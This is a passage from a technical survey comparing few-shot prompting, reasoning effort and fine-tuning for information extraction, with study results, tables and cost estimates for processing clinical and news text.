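In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why examples stop helping. They tested open models trained to follow instructions, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, not reasoning models. The tests used two sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, with 1,319 school word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, so even the zero-shot prompts produced a chain of thought.

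Widely used scoring scripts for GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer, so they can mark a correct response wrong. If a model puts the right answer, 18, in a box and then adds that the eggs will last 7 days, the script reads the 7. When the prompt includes worked examples, the model copies the way they end and finishes with "So the answer is 18", so the script reads the right number.

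Part of the apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from the evaluation script. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and reasoning in the examples with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase, some of the benefit remained.

They then corrected the script to read the box, and compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing eight examples, chosen by seven different methods. For recent models, adding examples made results about the same or worse. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three questions. Longer examples written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, did better than the traditional ones but rarely beat the zero-shot prompt.

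After the correction, examples still clearly helped older and weaker models such as Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models no longer need examples because they saw so much step-by-step reasoning during training.

They also conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, partly because replacing half the words in them with noise changed the scores little. Another of their results makes this doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times. The model's output had no random element, so adding the examples changed the outcome on 183 questions, correcting 92 answers and making 91 others wrong.

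Studies conflict on whether examples help true reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on competition mathematics and hard science questions. Worked examples with long reasoning lowered their accuracy, although the researchers had retrieved examples relevant to each question. The DeepSeek models did worse with the examples even though they had been trained on reasoning in the same style.

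*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) instead found that chain-of-thought prompting helped reasoning models in most settings. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one example was usually best, and the gains ranged from 303% for the smallest model to 467% for one with 32 billion parameters. The competition has only 30 problems, so these percentages are consistent with rises from 1 to 4 correct answers and from 3 to 17. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters should solve more than 3 problems on its own, so the plain prompt may have prevented it from finishing its answers or presenting them properly, which one example could fix without teaching it any mathematics.

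### Reasoning models on extraction tasks

Examples can help more in extraction than in mathematics, because the right answer in extraction depends partly on the annotators' conventions. The zeolite study by Rathore and colleagues tested DeepSeek with and without reasoning. On trigger words, reasoning added 5.4 points without examples and 0.7 with them. Two or three examples added 11.0 points without reasoning and 6.3 with it. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, gained 55 points from the same examples. Examples therefore kept much of their benefit where they showed an arbitrary boundary set by the annotators.

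*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) includes a test that varies the examples and the amount of reasoning separately, on a yes-or-no labelling task. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

| Reasoning | Zero-shot precision | Zero-shot recall | Zero-shot F1 | Few-shot precision | Few-shot recall | Few-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.844 | 0.817 |
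| low | 0.926 | 0.556 | 0.694 | 0.906 | 0.644 | 0.753 |
| medium | 0.963 | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.931 | 0.600 | 0.730 |
| high | 0.926 | 0.556 | 0.694 | 0.966 | 0.622 | 0.757 |

Reasoning made the model more selective. With the zero-shot prompt, it lowered recall by at least 20 points and F1 by 10 to 13. The model probably found reasons to reject borderline cases that the annotators had accepted. Examples did not improve F1 without reasoning but recovered up to 6 points with it, perhaps by showing which borderline cases the annotators accepted.

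These differences are small in absolute terms. The scores are consistent with a test set of 113 cases, 45 of them positive, so a 6-point difference in F1 comes from three or four more correct answers. Examples also cut another model's F1 from 0.657 to 0.475 at medium reasoning, so they don't always help.

Asking for reasoning in the prompt usually lowers models' scores on clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt for the answer alone with one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, using 95 models and 87 tasks, including entity and event extraction, in nine languages. The request for reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models, and the other 13 gained at most 2.2 points.

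Reasoning prompts lowered the scores of stronger models less. GPT-4o's average fell by 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.6. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons even without such a prompt, lost 2.1 points. Losses were larger when the reasoning was longer, even when Wu and colleagues compared both prompts on the same inputs, and smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the note. Some of the loss among weaker models may come from unreadable answers, since not every model gave a valid response to at least 90% of the reasoning prompts.

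Reasoning seems to help much more when the main work is searching a long document. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) ran three models as coding agents, which can write and run programs, on 100 documents. It varied only the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons.

| Model | F1, low effort | F1, medium | F1, extra high | Documents with no errors, low and extra high | Cents per page, low and extra high |
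|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.8 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 13% and 48% | 13.9 and 19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 51.3 | 74.2 | 89.3 | 11% and 55% | 2.6 and 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.2 | 84.8 | 92.4 | 32% and 64% | 5.5 and 43.0 |

Raising the effort setting alone added 14 to 38 points, more than most prompting gains. It also changes which model is the better buy, since Terra at extra high effort was cheaper and 13 points more accurate than Sol at low effort. At higher effort, the median time per document roughly doubled for Sol and Sonnet and more than quadrupled for Terra. Part of the improvement could come from fewer failed runs, which counted as zero. Even at the highest effort, the extractions from at least a third of the documents contained an error.

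Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee better extraction. In *MedicalBench* (2026), models had to find medical concepts in long notes that often only imply them. The reasoning model o3 had an F1 of 0.45, slightly below the 0.47 of GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. GPT-5 scored 0.55, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both reached 0.62. Because o3 also reasons, the ability to reason can't by itself explain why the later models did better.

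### What reasoning cannot supply

These results make more sense if we split an extraction into two steps. The model first has to settle on a convention, such as whether to keep *severe* in *severe headache*, and then has to apply it. With I for the instructions, E for the examples and x for the text, the chance of matching the annotators is roughly

P(match) = P(right convention | I, E) × P(right answer | right convention, x)

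Reasoning mainly makes a model more likely to apply an annotation convention correctly once it has picked the right one. Suppose a model picks the right convention half the time and then applies it correctly 80% of the time, so it matches the annotators in 40% of cases. If reasoning raises the 80% to 95%, the model matches them in about 48% of cases. If two examples in the prompt raise the chance of picking the right convention to 90%, it matches them in 72% of cases without reasoning and about 86% with it.

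The first factor also depends on training. A model may have learned the rules of a public collection such as CoNLL-2003 from papers that discuss it, and a newer model may have learned more of them. But no model can have learned a hospital's private codebook, so the prompt has to include the relevant rules.

*Think Before You Link* (2026) shows the same split with facts instead of conventions. It tested models on entity linking, where they matched names in several languages to entries in a database. Reasoning helped the models use facts they looked up but couldn't make up for missing ones. For rare entities, reasoning alone gave no significant improvement. When the models could also search for information, the reasoning versions did better and used one or two searches per name instead of three to five. Overall, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with search matched an 8-billion-parameter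 model without reasoning, and it beat the larger model by 5 to 7% on rare entities.

Reasoning models can still score low without training on the task when the schema is unusual. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* uses labels that also record whose condition a finding describes and whether the text affirms or denies it. The prompt listed 109 of these labels. GPT-OSS-120B, a large reasoning model, had a relaxed F1 of 0.265 without this training, and the best model tested this way reached 0.337. Encoder models trained on 1,672 labelled sentences scored about 0.84. The study did not test few-shot prompts, so it doesn't show how much examples would narrow this gap.

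A prompt can also state conventions as rules. In a 2025 competition to extract medical orders from conversations between doctors and patients, zero-shot entries using models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took most of the top places. According to *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025), these entries relied on detailed instructions, constrained decoding and reasoning. The entries differed in too many ways to attribute their success to any one of the three.

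Training can improve both a model's reasoning and its knowledge of how annotators label entities. *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained first on entity recognition examples with written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning. It beat GPT-4 by 12.3 points of F1 in zero-shot tests. The training examples taught both skills, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone.

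### What the developers recommend

Developers' advice has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, recommends short, direct prompts and advises against asking for step-by-step reasoning. It suggests starting without examples and adding a few if the output has more complex requirements, as most extraction schemas do. It also warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions can lead to poor results.

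Most of the evidence on that page comes from customers. One finance company reports that o1 gave stronger results on 52% of complex prompts about credit agreements, but not on the other 48%.

OpenAI's general guide compares a reasoning model to a senior colleague who can work out the details of a goal, and a GPT model to a junior one who needs explicit instructions. The distinction is less clear now that *Using GPT-6.2* recommends the low reasoning setting to developers who had switched reasoning off. That guide gives no advice about worked examples, but it does recommend describing the conventions of a code project, and an extraction schema is the same kind of information.

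GPT-6.2 also no longer accepts a temperature setting, so anyone who votes over several runs has to rely on the model's own variation or vary the prompt by shuffling the examples.

Anthropic has changed its advice on examples less. In 2024, it recommended three to five and told users that more examples meant better performance, especially on complex tasks. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no longer gives a number but still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format and structure. The guide says examples also work with reasoning if each one shows a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer.

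A general request to think thoroughly often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan. Anthropic also advises users to try asking for the required structure before enforcing it, because newer models can reliably match complex schemas. But it compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the organisation's norms, so prompts still need to explain them.

For a hospital, this suggests starting with definitions and rules but no examples, then testing a few examples and two or three reasoning-effort settings on labelled notes. OpenAI similarly advises starting with the smallest prompt that meets the product's requirements for GPT-5.5, and tuning the reasoning effort and output format on representative cases. Prompts carried over from older models may need shortening, starting with any request to think step by step.

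An OpenAI help page recommends trying a zero-shot prompt first, then a few-shot prompt, then fine-tuning if neither works, and illustrates this with keyword extraction. The zero-shot prompt only asks for keywords. The few-shot prompt adds two texts with their keywords, one of which is "text processing", although the text itself contains "processing language". A model could reason about the zero-shot prompt for a long time without learning that it may rephrase a keyword.

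## When a prompt can replace fine-tuning or labelled data

Fine-tuning, the last step in OpenAI's sequence, requires labelled examples and a round of training, and a prompt can remove the need for one without the other. Putting five hundred worked examples in a prompt avoids the training, but somebody still has to label them. A prompted model can also label texts for training a small model, which avoids most of the labelling, but the small model still has to be trained.

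| Approach | Human-labelled texts it uses | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | none | no |
| Prompt with fixed examples | about 5 to 500 | no |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | a whole training set, often thousands | no |
| Optimised prompt | about 90 to 1,000 | no |
| Small model trained on a prompted model's labels | about 100 | yes |
| Fine-tuned encoder or language model | hundreds to thousands | yes |

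Every approach also needs some labelled texts for testing. Retrieval and prompt optimisation use up labels much as fine-tuning does, even though they leave the model's weights unchanged.

The evidence that a prompt can replace weight updates is fairly encouraging for entity recognition, where GPT-4o with 500 fixed examples roughly matched a BERT model trained on up to 14,041 sentences. Whether a prompt can also replace labelled data is harder to answer, and most studies that compare prompting with fine-tuning test both questions at once.

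### Nine datasets in 2023

*Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning on nine datasets of entities, relations, events and event arguments. Both approaches had access to the same labelled examples, from one to about 20 per type. The prompted models included ChatGPT and two older OpenAI models, InstructGPT and Codex, while the fine-tuned ones were small models such as RoBERTa.

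The prompted models sometimes did better than the small models with one or five examples per type. They soon stopped improving as the number of examples grew, while the small models kept improving and were well ahead with hundreds of examples. Prompting also did relatively worse on schemas with many types.

One of the event datasets has 168 types, so twenty examples per type means up to 3,360 labelled examples. The fine-tuned model learned from all of them, while a prompt in 2023 could hold only a small part, which a program chose by similarity to the test sentence. Some of the gap therefore came from a limit on prompt length that has since mostly gone away. Longer prompts don't fully solve the problem of large schemas, though. A hundred examples give each of the four news types 25 examples on average, while even 500 examples give each of 168 event types only about three.

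Ma and colleagues also varied the prompt's wording, the number of examples and how they were chosen, and concluded that a different prompt was unlikely to reverse the result. The small models were much faster too. RoBERTa processed 500 sentences in 1.4 seconds on one relation dataset and 6.6 seconds on one event dataset, while Codex took two and a half to three minutes.

The large models were more useful for hard cases. In the combined system, a fine-tuned RoBERTa gives each candidate a probability for every label. If the highest probability is high enough, the program accepts that label. Otherwise it asks a large model to choose among the few most likely labels in a multiple-choice question. In one example, a writer covers an election for *The New Yorker*, and the large model must classify the name as a broadcast programme, a piece of writing, a media organisation or no known entity. It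 reasons that the name belongs to a magazine and picks media organisation.

This reduces a schema with dozens of types to a handful of options, and only a small share of the text needs a call to the large model. The system raised F1 by an average of 2.4 points over earlier methods. When the large model also reviewed the easy cases, results got worse because it tended to find entities and relations where there were none.

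### Twelve biomedical datasets in 2025

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 13B and a medical version of LLaMA on 12 datasets, four of which are extraction tasks. The table compares results on those four with results on two sets of medical questions. "Best prompt" means the best result with zero, one or five fixed examples. Scores are F1 for extraction and accuracy for questions.

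| Dataset | Best published fine-tuned model | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, best prompt | LLaMA 2, best prompt | LLaMA 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.628 | 0.915 |
| Diseases (NCBI Disease) | 0.909 | 0.583 | 0.639 | 0.485 | 0.868 |
| Chemical–protein relations | 0.734 | 0.325 | 0.376 | 0.139 | 0.461 |
| Drug interactions | 0.792 | 0.297 | 0.331 | 0.178 | 0.622 |
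| Licensing exam questions (MedQA) | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.350 | 0.446 |
| Research questions (PubMedQA) | 0.734 | 0.628 | 0.758 | 0.600 | 0.804 |

The two LLaMA 2 columns compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, which the comparison between Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 did not do. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA 2's scores by 29 to 44 points on the extraction tasks. The fine-tuned LLaMA 2 also scored 8 to 29 points higher than GPT-4 with its best prompt, even though LLaMA 2 is a much weaker model.

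GPT-4 beat the best published fine-tuned model on the exam questions by almost 30 points, even without examples in the prompt. The questions require medical knowledge and reasoning, which GPT-4 already has, whereas extraction depends more on the annotators' conventions.

GPT-4 with five examples averaged 0.49 over all 12 datasets. The paper's introduction gives the best prompted model's average as 0.51, compared with 0.65 for earlier fine-tuned models, but 0.51 is the score of the fine-tuned LLaMA 2. These averages don't mean much because they mix F1, accuracy and a word-overlap score for summaries.

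The best published scores come from elaborate systems. For NCBI Disease, the researchers had also generated a large set of automatically labelled examples. But a plainer fine-tuned BioBERT scored 0.892 on the same test and found 863 of the 960 diseases, while the prompted models found at most 512. Prompting might have done better with more than five examples. Choosing examples similar to each input did not help on the four extraction tasks, though it did help in the entity recognition tests by Zhang and colleagues.

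### A half-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.4

GPT-4 is now old, so a comparison with newer models is more informative. In June 2026, Christou and Tsoumakas reported that a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 at identifying the relation between two marked entities. They trained it on up to 200,000 labelled examples, pooled from seven benchmarks of news, web and encyclopedia text. The table shows average F1 over the seven benchmarks.

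| Model | Fine-tuned? | Examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | yes | 2 | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa base | yes | not applicable | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 0 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | yes | 0 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 0 | 0.662 |

Qwen's 13.5-point lead over GPT-5.4 depends on two worked examples in its prompt. A version trained and tested without examples led by only 2 points. Without examples, the larger Llama model still beat GPT-5.4 on all seven datasets. RoBERTa, an encoder, did as well as the fine-tuned language models, so the advantage comes from training on the labels.

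GPT-5.4's prompt was minimal, but it included the allowed labels and an instruction to choose exactly one, so a missing label list can't explain the gap. Christou and Tsoumakas tested prompts with and without the list only on their own tuned models, where including it lowered F1 by 3.2 points on average. A tuned model has already learned the labels, so the list only adds length, whereas GPT-5.4 could learn them only from the prompt.

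The prompt gave no definitions of the relations, no worked examples and no chance to reason. GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting of no reasoning, and answers were limited to 64 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, gave a valid label less than 11% of the time under the same conditions, most likely because it reached the token limit while still reasoning. The researchers left it out of the comparison.

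Nobody varied GPT-5.4's prompt, so we don't know how much of the 13.5 points a better one would recover. Results on CoNLL04, one of the seven datasets, suggest that it could recover some of them. The dataset's five relations depend entirely on the types of the two entities, so a five-line lookup table scores 1.000 without any model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.926 with a prompt that gave the entity types but not the table, and adding those five lines would have closed the gap.

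PG-Fiction, a collection of relations in novels, is at the other extreme. GPT-4o labelled it and used 90 labels that were not in the documented schema of 48. The best tuned small model scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324, partly because a model trained on the collection learns GPT-4o's labelling patterns along with the task. On a collection of biographies labelled by people, the corresponding scores were 0.917 and 0.832. GPT-5.4 also returned invalid labels for 13% of the PG-Fiction examples, which constrained decoding could have prevented.

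On the whole, the study compares the value of 200,000 labelled examples, which few organisations have, with that of a prompt containing almost none of the annotators' rules. More than a third of the examples came from a collection built automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts. This was possible only because the relations were already in the database.

### Eleven models on Spanish psychiatric notes

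*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest of these comparisons on clinical records. It tested 11 open models on finding 109 concepts, such as hopelessness, delusions and poor insight, in notes from a Colombian psychiatric hospital. The records had to stay in a secure environment, so the study could not use models that run on a provider's servers.

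They prompted the models with one yes-or-no question per concept and note, without definitions. The few-shot prompts also included up to five phrases that clinicians had marked for that concept. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,477 labelled notes and tested all versions on 358 others. The table shows macro-F1 for seven of the models.

| Model | No examples | Up to 5 phrases | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
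| Mistral Small 24B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Aya 8B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning improved all 11 models, and the worst fine-tuned model (0.75) scored slightly higher than the best prompted one (0.74). The prompted models found most of the concepts but also reported many that weren't there. Aya 8B, for example, had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.13 without examples. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.20 to 0.83, so a model's score with a bare prompt can be a poor guide to how well it will do after training.

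The prompts included only five common phrases per concept, a tiny part of what the 1,477 notes contain, and no borderline cases. Definitions or longer lists of examples would probably have raised precision. The models were also fairly old, and the strongest current ones might have needed less help. So the study shows that fine-tuning is better than a simple prompt for small and medium-sized open models, but not how much a careful prompt would narrow the gap.

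Prompting also took more computation. Asking about each concept in each note separately required 39,022 calls for the test set, while the fine-tuned models processed each note once and listed everything they found.

An older system of hand-built text patterns scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered. It beat all the prompted models, and only six of the 11 fine-tuned models scored higher. The patterns beat every fine-tuned model on nine concepts, including cocaine and a form of electroconvulsive therapy, which the notes express in only two or three ways. For fields like these, a few lines of code can replace both prompting and fine-tuning.

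Frydman-Gani and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on 309 notes from a second hospital. Macro-F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16, and the larger models generally lost less. A hospital could therefore start from another hospital's fine-tuned model, if the other hospital could share it.

### Letting a prompted model label the training data

A model fine-tuned on patient records is difficult to share because it might reproduce parts of them. Frydman-Gani and colleagues worked around this by training a model entirely on invented notes. They took short phrases that clinicians had marked, like those a patient might use to describe a symptom, and checked that they identified nobody. They then asked Llama 3 70B to write clinical sentences containing the phrases. Mistral Small, trained on 1,223 documents assembled from these sentences, scored 0.79 on the real test notes, 7 points below the version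 trained on real notes but 5 points above the best prompt.

The labels mattered more than the text. Llama often mentioned symptoms besides the requested one, and at first these had no labels. A model trained on that data scored only 0.49, presumably because it had learned to ignore symptoms. After the older pattern system labelled the extra mentions, raising the total from 3,440 labels to 5,427, the score rose to 0.79. The method therefore relied on earlier human labelling for both the marked phrases and the patterns.

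Zhang and colleagues used a prompted model to label real text instead, and started with much less human work. They applied the method to the five subjects of CrossNER:

1. People label 100 sentences on a subject.
2. A word-overlap search finds the ten most similar unlabelled Wikipedia sentences for each of them, and the program adds 1,000 random ones, for a total of 2,000.
3. DeepSeek-V3 labels the 2,000 sentences with the 100 human-labelled ones in its prompt.
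4. It goes back over the half of the sentences it was least confident about, in separate reviews for invented entities, missing entities and wrong types.
5. BERT trains on the result and does all further extraction.

The confidence in step 4 is the average log probability of the tokens in the tagged entities:

confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave those n tokens. The value is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of every tagged word, and less certain words lower it. A sentence in which the model tagged nothing has no such tokens, so the measure cannot show whether the model missed an entity there.

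| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GLiNER, an encoder for entities, fine-tuned on the 100 human-labelled sentences | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the 100 sentences in its prompt | 79.4 |
| the same, with the three reviews | 81.9 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 model-labelled sentences | 83.0 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 model-labelled sentences, half of them reviewed | 84.8 |

BERT, trained on data labelled by a prompted model, beat that model by 5.4 points. Part of this lead comes from the reviews. The lead is 2.9 points when both models have reviews and 3.6 when neither does.

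BERT can do better than its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, probably because many of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes vary from one sentence to the next and so partly cancel out over 2,000 examples. A mistake that DeepSeek-V3 makes every time, such as listing a mother's diabetes as the patient's, would go into BERT's training data.

In further tests on two of the five subjects, gains levelled off at about 75 to 100 human-labelled sentences and 2,500 model-labelled ones. GPT-4o gave the best results as the labelling model. DeepSeek-V3 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model came close, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was far behind.

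CrossNER has at most 200 human-labelled training sentences per subject, so nobody could train BERT on 2,000 human labels to see how much better they are than a model's labels. The unlabelled sentences were close in style to the test sentences, so a hospital would want to take unlabelled sentences from its own notes. It may also need a labelling model that runs on its own hardware.

### The cost of processing a million sentences

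The accuracy figures don't include running cost, which can decide whether prompting is practical for a large amount of text. Suppose a company has 100 labelled sentences and wants to find the entities in a million more, sending one new sentence per call. If each example takes 60 tokens, including its tagged copy, putting all 100 in the prompt adds 6,000 tokens to every call. Over a million calls, the examples use 6 billion tokens, which cost $6,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens. The new sentences add $30, and the tagged answers add $150 at an assumed $5 per million output tokens.

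Many providers charge less for text that stays the same at the start of every prompt, because they can process it once and reuse the result. If this caching cuts the price of the fixed examples by 90%, they cost $600. A company with a large labelled collection could instead retrieve five examples for each sentence. Caching doesn't reduce their price, because they change with every sentence, but they come to only 300 tokens, or $300 for the million calls.

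Zhang and colleagues cite a price of $42.85 per 100 sentences labelled by humans and $0.41 per 100 labelled by a model. At the assumed token prices, labelling 2,000 sentences with the long prompt costs $12. The cost of training BERT is negligible because five passes over the 14,041 news sentences took about three minutes on one high-end processor. If BERT runs at the slower of the two RoBERTa speeds above, it processes a million sentences in under four hours, which costs about $7 at an assumed $2 an hour.

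| Method | Human labelling | Model labelling | Processing a million sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples in every prompt | $43 | | $6,180 | $6,223 |
| The same, with caching | $43 | | $780 | $823 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 model-labelled sentences | $43 | $12 | $7 | $62 |
| BERT trained on 14,041 human-labelled sentences | $6,017 | | $7 | $6,024 |

At these prices, the uncached prompt costs about as much as having people label a training set the size of CoNLL-2003. BERT trained on model labels costs about a hundredth as much as either. These figures leave out the work of setting up and maintaining a model, which is often the largest expense. If F is the fixed cost of building the small model, and the two prices are what each method costs per sentence, the small model pays for itself after

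break-even = F / (price by prompt − price by small model)

sentences. With $1,000 of staff time and the $12 for model labelling, this is about 164,000 sentences without caching and 1.3 million with it. Anyone processing 20,000 sentences should therefore use the prompt.

Long documents raise the cost of prompts with many examples, and expert labelling raises the cost of training data. If a clinical note is 1,000 tokens long, including 100 example notes in the prompt costs 10 cents per call, or $500 for 5,000 notes. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on a note and each clinician's time costs $100 an hour, labelling the 1,477 training notes in the psychiatric study would cost about $24,600. A hospital with a few thousand notes a year might never recover that through cheaper processing, so it would need the extra accuracy to justify the expense.

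Prices have fallen a lot since the earlier studies. Chen and colleagues paid about $2 per 100 sentences for GPT-4 with only five examples, so a million sentences would have cost about $20,000.

### Private text, changing schemas and hosted fine-tuning

Some organisations can't send their text to a provider. They can still prompt an open model on their own hardware, but the open models that fit tend to be weaker and to gain more from fine-tuning, as with the psychiatric notes. A small tuned model is also easier to run. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model needs about 0.5 GB when compressed, and Christou and Tsoumakas estimate that it classifies an example in 180 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

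A prompt is easier to change than a fine-tuned model. If a hospital decides to record vaping separately from smoking, it can add a line to the prompt and run it the same day. An encoder such as RoBERTa can only return labels it was trained on, so the hospital would have to label new examples and retrain it. Using a prompted model as the labeller reduces this work, since relabelling 2,000 sentences costs a few dollars, but someone still has to update the 100 human-labelled ones. With either method, the test set needs new labels too.

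A prompt for a hosted model also depends on the provider, which may withdraw the model or change its behaviour. A team that has the weights of its own tuned model can keep using it indefinitely.

Providers can withdraw fine-tuning as well. In 2026 OpenAI began winding down self-serve fine-tuning, which let customers train their own versions of its models. Xi and colleagues got their best rare-disease results from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, and a team starting now may not be able to repeat that. Most teams increasingly have to choose between prompting a strong hosted model and tuning a weaker open one, so the relevant comparisons are between different models, such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen.

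Tuning an open model doesn't take a large computer. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each of their smallest models in about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. Training Mistral Small on the invented psychiatric notes took about four hours on one processor with 24 GB of memory. The team still needs someone who can run the training and notice when it has gone wrong.

### Which conditions favour which choice

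A zero-shot prompt is the best choice when there are few documents, the schema is still changing, and someone can write down the rules. It works best with a strong model and fields that leave little room for interpretation, like most of the lymphedema fields that GPT-5 filled in correctly without examples. Simple text patterns cost even less for the fields they can cover.

Fixed examples in the prompt make sense when the rules are hard to put into words and a team can label up to a few hundred texts. The evidence is strongest for recognising entities of a few types. It is weaker for relations and for schemas with a hundred types, where a few hundred examples leave too few per type. Retrieving examples suits a team that already has a large labelled collection but can't train a model or needs to keep the schema flexible. If the schema is stable and the team can train a model, the same collection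 is usually more useful as training data.

A small model trained on a prompted model's labels suits large volumes of text with a stable schema. Training it requires plenty of unlabelled text of the same kind. The prompted model must also do well on a test set, because the small model will copy its consistent mistakes.

Fine-tuning on human labels is worthwhile when the labelling conventions are unusual, the schema is large, or the text must stay in-house and only modest models are available there. The choice is easy when the labels already exist, as they often do where staff have coded records by hand for years.

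A team unsure whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning can label in stages. With 100 labelled notes for testing and another 50 for examples, it can compare prompts with 0, 25 and 50 examples. If the score is still rising at 50, more labels are likely to help, and the team can also use them for fine-tuning later. If the score has levelled off well below what the project needs, a longer prompt probably won't be enough, and the next step is to train a model on all the labels.

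## What an elicitation gain is worth

An elicitation gain is an improvement that comes from using a fixed model better, for example by adding 25 or 50 examples to the prompt. Researchers have expressed these gains as errors removed, labelled examples saved and equivalent extra training compute. A gain can look large in one unit and trivial in another, and the conversions into labelled examples and compute rest on assumptions that often fail.

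### Errors removed

A gain in points takes no account of how many errors there were to fix. Dividing by the original errors corrects for this:

share of errors removed = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

On the MedQA exam questions, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple five-example prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. GPT-4 got 18.6% of the answers wrong with the simple prompt, so the 8.8-point gain removes 8.8 / 18.6 = 47% of the errors. Compared with Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, GPT-4's score with Medprompt is 3.7 points higher, with 27% fewer errors.

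| Comparison on MedQA | Gain in points | Fewer wrong answers (of 1,273) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt to Medprompt | 8.8 | 112 | 47% |
| Med-PaLM 2 to GPT-4 with Medprompt | 3.7 | 47 | 27% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt to o1-preview | 5.8 | 74 | 59% |

Only the top row shows an elicitation gain, because the other two rows compare different models. The move to o1-preview adds fewer points than Medprompt did but removes a larger share of the remaining errors. The same gain in points removes a larger share of errors when the starting score is higher. Going from 96% to 98% halves the errors, while going from 20% to 22% removes 2.5% of them. Anyone reporting a small gain on an easy test therefore has a reason to report the share of errors removed instead of the points gained.

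The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Suppose 3% of the answer key is wrong and a good model misses all of those questions. Then only 15.6% of the answers were fixable errors at the start, and Medprompt removed 56% of them, not 47%. The highest achievable score can be much lower in extraction. On the cancer corpus where annotators agreed only 53 to 62 times out of 100, a model with an F1 of 60 may have few real errors left to remove.

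For F1, the quantity that shrinks is

1 − F1 = (wrong outputs + missed items) / (outputs + true items)

With 500 fixed examples, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 67.5 to 88.8 on news and from 47.9 to 57.5 on social media posts. The gain on news was about twice as large in points, but the difference in the share of errors removed was wider, with 1 − F1 falling by 66% on news and 18% on the posts. For a hospital that corrects extracted records by hand, the share of errors removed is close to the share of corrections saved. That share doesn't measure reading time saved, because nobody knows in advance which records are wrong.

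### Labelled examples saved

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, expressed the benefit of a prompt as a number of training examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter encoder, in two ways. One version had a generic output layer, called a head, which turns the model's representation of a text into a class. The other used a prompt that turned each input into a text with a blank, which the model filled with a word such as "Yes" or "No". A fixed table converted the word into a class.

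Both versions trained on the same labelled examples, from ten up to the full training set, with four runs at each size. The value of the prompt is the average difference in the number of examples the two versions needed to reach the same accuracy, over the range of accuracy that both reached.

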